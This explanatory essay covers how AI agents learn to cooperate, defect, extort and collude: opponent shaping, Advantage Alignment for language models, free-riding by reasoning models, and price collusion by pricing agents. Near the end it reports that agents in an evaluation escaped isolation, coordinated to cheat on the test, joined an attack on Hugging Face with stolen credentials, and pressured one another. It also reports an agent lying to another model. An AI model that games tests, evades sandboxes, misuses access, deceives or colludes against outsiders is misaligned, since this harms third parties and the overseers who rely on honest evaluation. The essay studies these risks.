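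A selfish payer can do even better by defecting and offering its partner slightly more than 1 point to cooperate. At 1.1 points, the payer earns 3.9 and the partner 1.1. Unlike a contract that takes effect only when both sides accept it, separate payments don't guarantee that either side gets anything back.

### Shaping what a partner learns

Opponent shaping takes advantage of the fact that the partner is learning too. The agent chooses its strategy partly for how it will change the partner's next update. In the method of Foerster and colleagues, known as LOLA, the agent assumes that its partner is about to take one ordinary gradient step and maximises the payoff it would get after that step. For strategies with one adjustable number each, θ₁ and θ₂, its update is

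δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

Here δ is the agent's step size and η is the partner's. The added term is the product of how much the agent gains when the partner's strategy changes and how much the agent can influence that change.

Suppose two agents in a long match each cooperate half the time, whatever has happened before. If one became more responsive while still cooperating half the time overall, its current payoff wouldn't change, so independent learning doesn't favor the change. But each unit of responsiveness adds 3.5 to the payoff the partner gets from each unit of its own cooperation, and each unit of the partner's cooperation is worth 3.5 to the agent. With step sizes of 0.1, the added term therefore raises responsiveness by 3.5 × 3.5 × 0.01, or about 0.12. Once responsiveness passes 0.43, the partner gains by cooperating more.

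In a single round, where the partner has no earlier moves to respond to, the added term makes a LOLA agent move towards defection even faster than an independent learner. This is because the partner gains 2 points by switching to defection if the agent cooperates, but only 1 point if the agent defects.

In the repeated game, two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat. A LOLA agent also earned more than an independent learner, and Foerster and colleagues found no further gain from trying to exploit LOLA with a more elaborate gradient method. However, LOLA assumes that its partner is an independent learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is inconsistent when both players use LOLA, since each expects to shape the other without adapting itself. LOLA also can't shape a partner that never learns, such as a fixed defector.

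Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, do not assume a particular learning rule for the partner. Their agent plays a long series of games and can see how its partner's behaviour changes from game to game. If the partner updates its strategy after a batch of parallel games, a move in one game can affect how the partner later plays in all of them. The algorithm therefore gives each move credit for later payoffs across the whole batch. This method requires the partner to update several times while the agent's own learned parameters stay fixed.

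A shaping agent that meets only independent learners learns to extort them, but when two shaping agents meet, their attempts to extort each other push both towards cooperation. Training therefore needs both kinds of partner, because independent learners give an agent a reason to move away from always defecting, and other shaping agents make one-sided extortion hard to maintain.

### Working out who the partner is

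Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues got a similar result without building in any model of the partner's learning (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, 2026). Each agent played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half of them against another learning agent and half against a simple program with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they were facing, so they had to work it out from the partner's moves.

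Weis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate with each other under two different training algorithms. When the researchers removed the random programs or told the agents who their partners were, the agents ended up defecting.

The researchers then broke the process into steps. An agent trained only against random programs learned to identify its partner and adapt within a match. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of that agent learned to extort it. When two of these extorting agents trained against each other, both became more cooperative.

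The ability to adapt therefore makes cooperation possible but also makes an agent exploitable. If a company released a model that adapts during conversations but is otherwise fixed, competitors might be able to train against it for as long as they liked. Weis and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to large language models, but they tested it only on small networks in a two-player game.

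*The Reciprocity Gradient* applies a related idea to reputation. Its learner models how other agents act and judge each other, then uses these models to calculate how changing its own behaviour would affect its later earnings through everyone's reputations. The learner needs enough public observations to model the others accurately.

The new learner in *The Reciprocity Gradient* earned about 99 per cent of the full-cooperation benchmark, but only 79 per cent when no pair met twice. Competing methods learned to treat all partners the same, whatever their reputations. The new learner used small networks and was usually the only learner among agents with fixed rules. In one prisoner's dilemma, it also learned to exploit partners in good standing for the 5-point payoff. The paper therefore shows that an agent can learn to use a reputation system, but not that a population of such learners would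 maintain one.

### Training language models on their own payoffs

Piche and colleagues tested whether learning from human writing first makes language models less likely to end up defecting when they later learn from game payoffs. They trained several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games. When each agent learned from its own payoff, all of them became greedy, including those that had started out fairly cooperative.

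In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide some coins each round that are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. Neither knows the other's value, so they exchange messages before making their proposals. They earn the most over time if both are honest and whoever values the coins more takes them all. The greedy agents told the truth about their values and then asked for all the coins anyway.

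Piche and colleagues then adapted a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the average result at that point. The method replaces the agent's own advantage at time t, A₁(t), with

A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

A₂(t) is the partner's advantage, γ is the discount factor, β sets the strength of the effect, and the sum covers all earlier steps k. Suppose a generous move has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner. With β at 0.5 and no discounting, training encourages the move by 2 if the agent's past advantages add up to +2, but discourages it by 4 if they add up to −2. The agent learns to be generous only when things have been going well for it.

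The table shows the row player's average points per round in Trust-and-Split, for Qwen models with 7 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Against own-payoff agent | Against summed-payoff agent | Against Advantage Alignment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Summed payoffs | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Training on summed payoffs gave the best result when every agent did it, but a greedy agent could then earn slightly more than the cooperators. Selection would therefore favour greedy agents at any mixture of the two. Advantage Alignment has a tipping point against greedy agents, like Copycat's in *The Evolution of Trust*. Calculated from these averages, that point is about 10 per cent of a large population that meets at random, and above it Advantage Alignment earns more than greedy agents.

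The Advantage Alignment agent is also somewhat selfish, since it took more than its share from unconditional cooperators. Still, when Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to earn as much as possible against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate. The same kind of training against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, produced an agent that sometimes lied about which player valued the coins more, and the larger model accepted its claims.

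The method isn't reliable yet. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to transfer the method to a different model family, Olmo, failed. Training also requires access to the other agent's rewards, which a competing company is unlikely to share.

### Do reasoning models free-ride?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, reasoning models contributed less to the public good than models without special training in reasoning. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found the same in a single-round game with four players. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 trials.

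| Model without reasoning | Contributed | Reasoning version or counterpart | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 93% |

When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o reason through 15 steps before deciding, its contribution rate fell from 96 to 33 per cent.

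Defecting in a single round maximizes a player's own payoff, so these results don't show that reasoning models fail to understand cooperation. The results of the repeated games are more worrying. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o contributed less over time. In groups with two of each, the overall contribution rate ended below half.

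More reasoning didn't always mean lower contributions. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 of its 20 tokens between the lowest and highest reasoning settings. Its agents also punished more at the higher setting, and its earnings fell from 43.7 to 37.0 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

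Whether a model reasons is no longer a good guide to whether it can sustain cooperation. Earlier reasoning models generally free-rode, while other models cooperated, but newer models don't follow this pattern. In CoopEval, where models were told to maximise their own points, Gemini 3 Flash defected in single rounds but could cooperate almost fully in repeated play, with or without reasoning.

These newer results don't overturn what Piche and colleagues found, because CoopEval gave models instructions and did not train them on payoffs. The largest models might respond differently to such training, but none of these experiments tested that.

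### Moral rewards

A developer can also reward a model for following a moral rule. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi trained a small Gemma model this way on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. Another penalised the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. Moral training could make a model abandon a selfish strategy it had learned earlier, and some of what it learned carried over to other simple games.

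A model that maximises summed payoffs is easier to exploit than one trained with the penalty, because it keeps cooperating with a defector, like the summed-payoff agents in Trust-and-Split. The penalty applies only after the partner has cooperated, so a model trained with it can stop cooperating with a defector without being penalised. But the penalty applies whether the partner cooperated on something useful or something harmful.

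### When cooperation means higher prices

Two competing sellers cooperate with each other by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting. Suppose their profits follow the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and each seller who keeps its price high costs customers 4 points. If both do, they earn 6 points between them instead of 2, but customers lose 8. Training on the sellers' summed payoffs would teach them to keep prices high, even though sellers and customers together would be 4 points worse off.

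Sellers' algorithms can learn to keep prices high without a shared reward. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple reinforcement learners set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The learners couldn't communicate, and each learned from its own profit. On a scale from 0 (competitive profit) to 1 (monopoly profit), two sellers typically reached between 0.7 and 0.9. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

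Independent learning therefore doesn't always end in defection. These learners could respond to the previous round's prices, and they experimented for a very long time before settling on a strategy, so they had the chance to discover that undercutting leads to retaliation. Profits were lower with more sellers, at 0.64 for three and 0.56 for four. Larger groups find it harder to cooperate, which is a problem when they need to provide a public good, but here it protects customers.

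Language models can reach high prices much faster because they don't have to learn from scratch. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing agents based on GPT-4 soon charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the prompt affected how high the prices went.

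An agent can also harm outsiders while serving its own user faithfully. Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) compares agents that strike deals at everyone else's expense to a cartel, and names collusion as one of the risks its project will study. Checking separately whether each agent obeys its user would miss collusion between sellers' agents to raise prices, because the sellers want high prices.

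### Agents that risked their own tasks for the group

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test in which tens of thousands of agents each had to exploit a particular software vulnerability. Many of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and began working together to cheat on the test. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

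The evaluation organisation METR examined the incident in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some of the agents' research required one of them to try something that might make it fail its own task. The others would benefit, since the volunteer might no longer be running when the results came in. Coordinating agents recruited volunteers, preferring those with little budget left, and sometimes pressured them.

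One agent agreed to such an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent told it that its score was already lost and that the information would save hundreds of others. The first agent wrote that it didn't want to throw away its remaining budget, but apparently decided to go ahead. In a different experiment, other agents persuaded one to volunteer while it still had a very large budget. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," it reasoned. "Sacrifice rational."

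Many volunteers believed that they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little to lose. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of passing and could raise the chances of 500 others by 1 percentage point each. By volunteering, it would give up 0.01 expected passes and add 5 for the others, so it would need to value another agent's success only 0.2 per cent as much as its own to justify volunteering. Such choices are therefore weak evidence of strong altruism. Not every agent volunteered, either. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment removed its own version just before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

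METR didn't notice agents free-riding on each other's work, although the agents did prefer work that might help with their own tasks. This isn't a retest of the public goods experiments, because information about the test was useful to every agent no matter how many others had it, and agents with impossible tasks had little to gain by working alone.

The cause of this helpfulness isn't clear. METR mentions that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but it did not investigate whether this explains their behaviour. In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin hypothesises that training on shared goals might be responsible, or that the models might be imitating human solidarity or giving in to persuasion. Repeating the experiment with models trained with and without shared rewards could test the first hypothesis.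 METR's findings are also limited because it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and it warns that these agents were often unreliable.

### Cooperating only when it helps

In principle, a reward that counts the effects on everyone can encourage good cooperation and discourage bad cooperation. In the pricing example, suppose a seller's reward includes both sellers' profits and the 4 points that customers lose from each high price. The slope for keeping prices high is then 3 − 2q − 4, or −1 − 2q, so the seller learns to lower its price. If cooperation harmed nobody, the same reward would give a slope of 3 − 2q, and the agent would learn to cooperate.

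However, the trainer has to measure the harm properly. If the reward counts only half of the customers' losses, the slope becomes 1 − 2q, and keeping the price high increases the reward whenever the other seller keeps its price high less than half the time. In practice, outsiders may be hard to identify, and their losses may appear only after training has ended.

Teaching agents to recognise harm isn't enough either. Many of the agents METR studied wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. At least one refused because it thought the activity was malicious. Another avoided rebooting or deleting the company's machines but kept using its stolen credentials. The group did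 hold back from one kind of harm, after an agent that was considering emailing a researcher to get access to a dataset recognised that this could be manipulation and asked the others for their consent.

A model's moral judgments may also be inconsistent. The Centre for Human Progress cites a 2026 study in which four leading models changed their judgments in up to 22 per cent of cases when the same considerations came in a different order. Other agents could exploit this by presenting a harmful plan in the order that makes it sound best.

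More direct training would use pairs of games that have the same payoffs for the players but different effects on outsiders, with cooperation helping them in one game and harming them in the other. An agent could then do well only by paying attention to the outsiders. Developers would need to test the agent in unfamiliar settings and with partners that pressed it to join in harmful cooperation. None of the experiments described here trained agents this way and then tested both their willingness to help and their willingness to refuse.

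Agents that learned to refuse to collude would still face selection. If sellers keep prices high by playing tit-for-tat in ten-round matches, each earns 30 points a match, while a rare seller that always undercuts earns 14. Users who copy the most profitable agents would therefore copy the colluders, unless colluding carried an expected penalty of more than 16 points a match.
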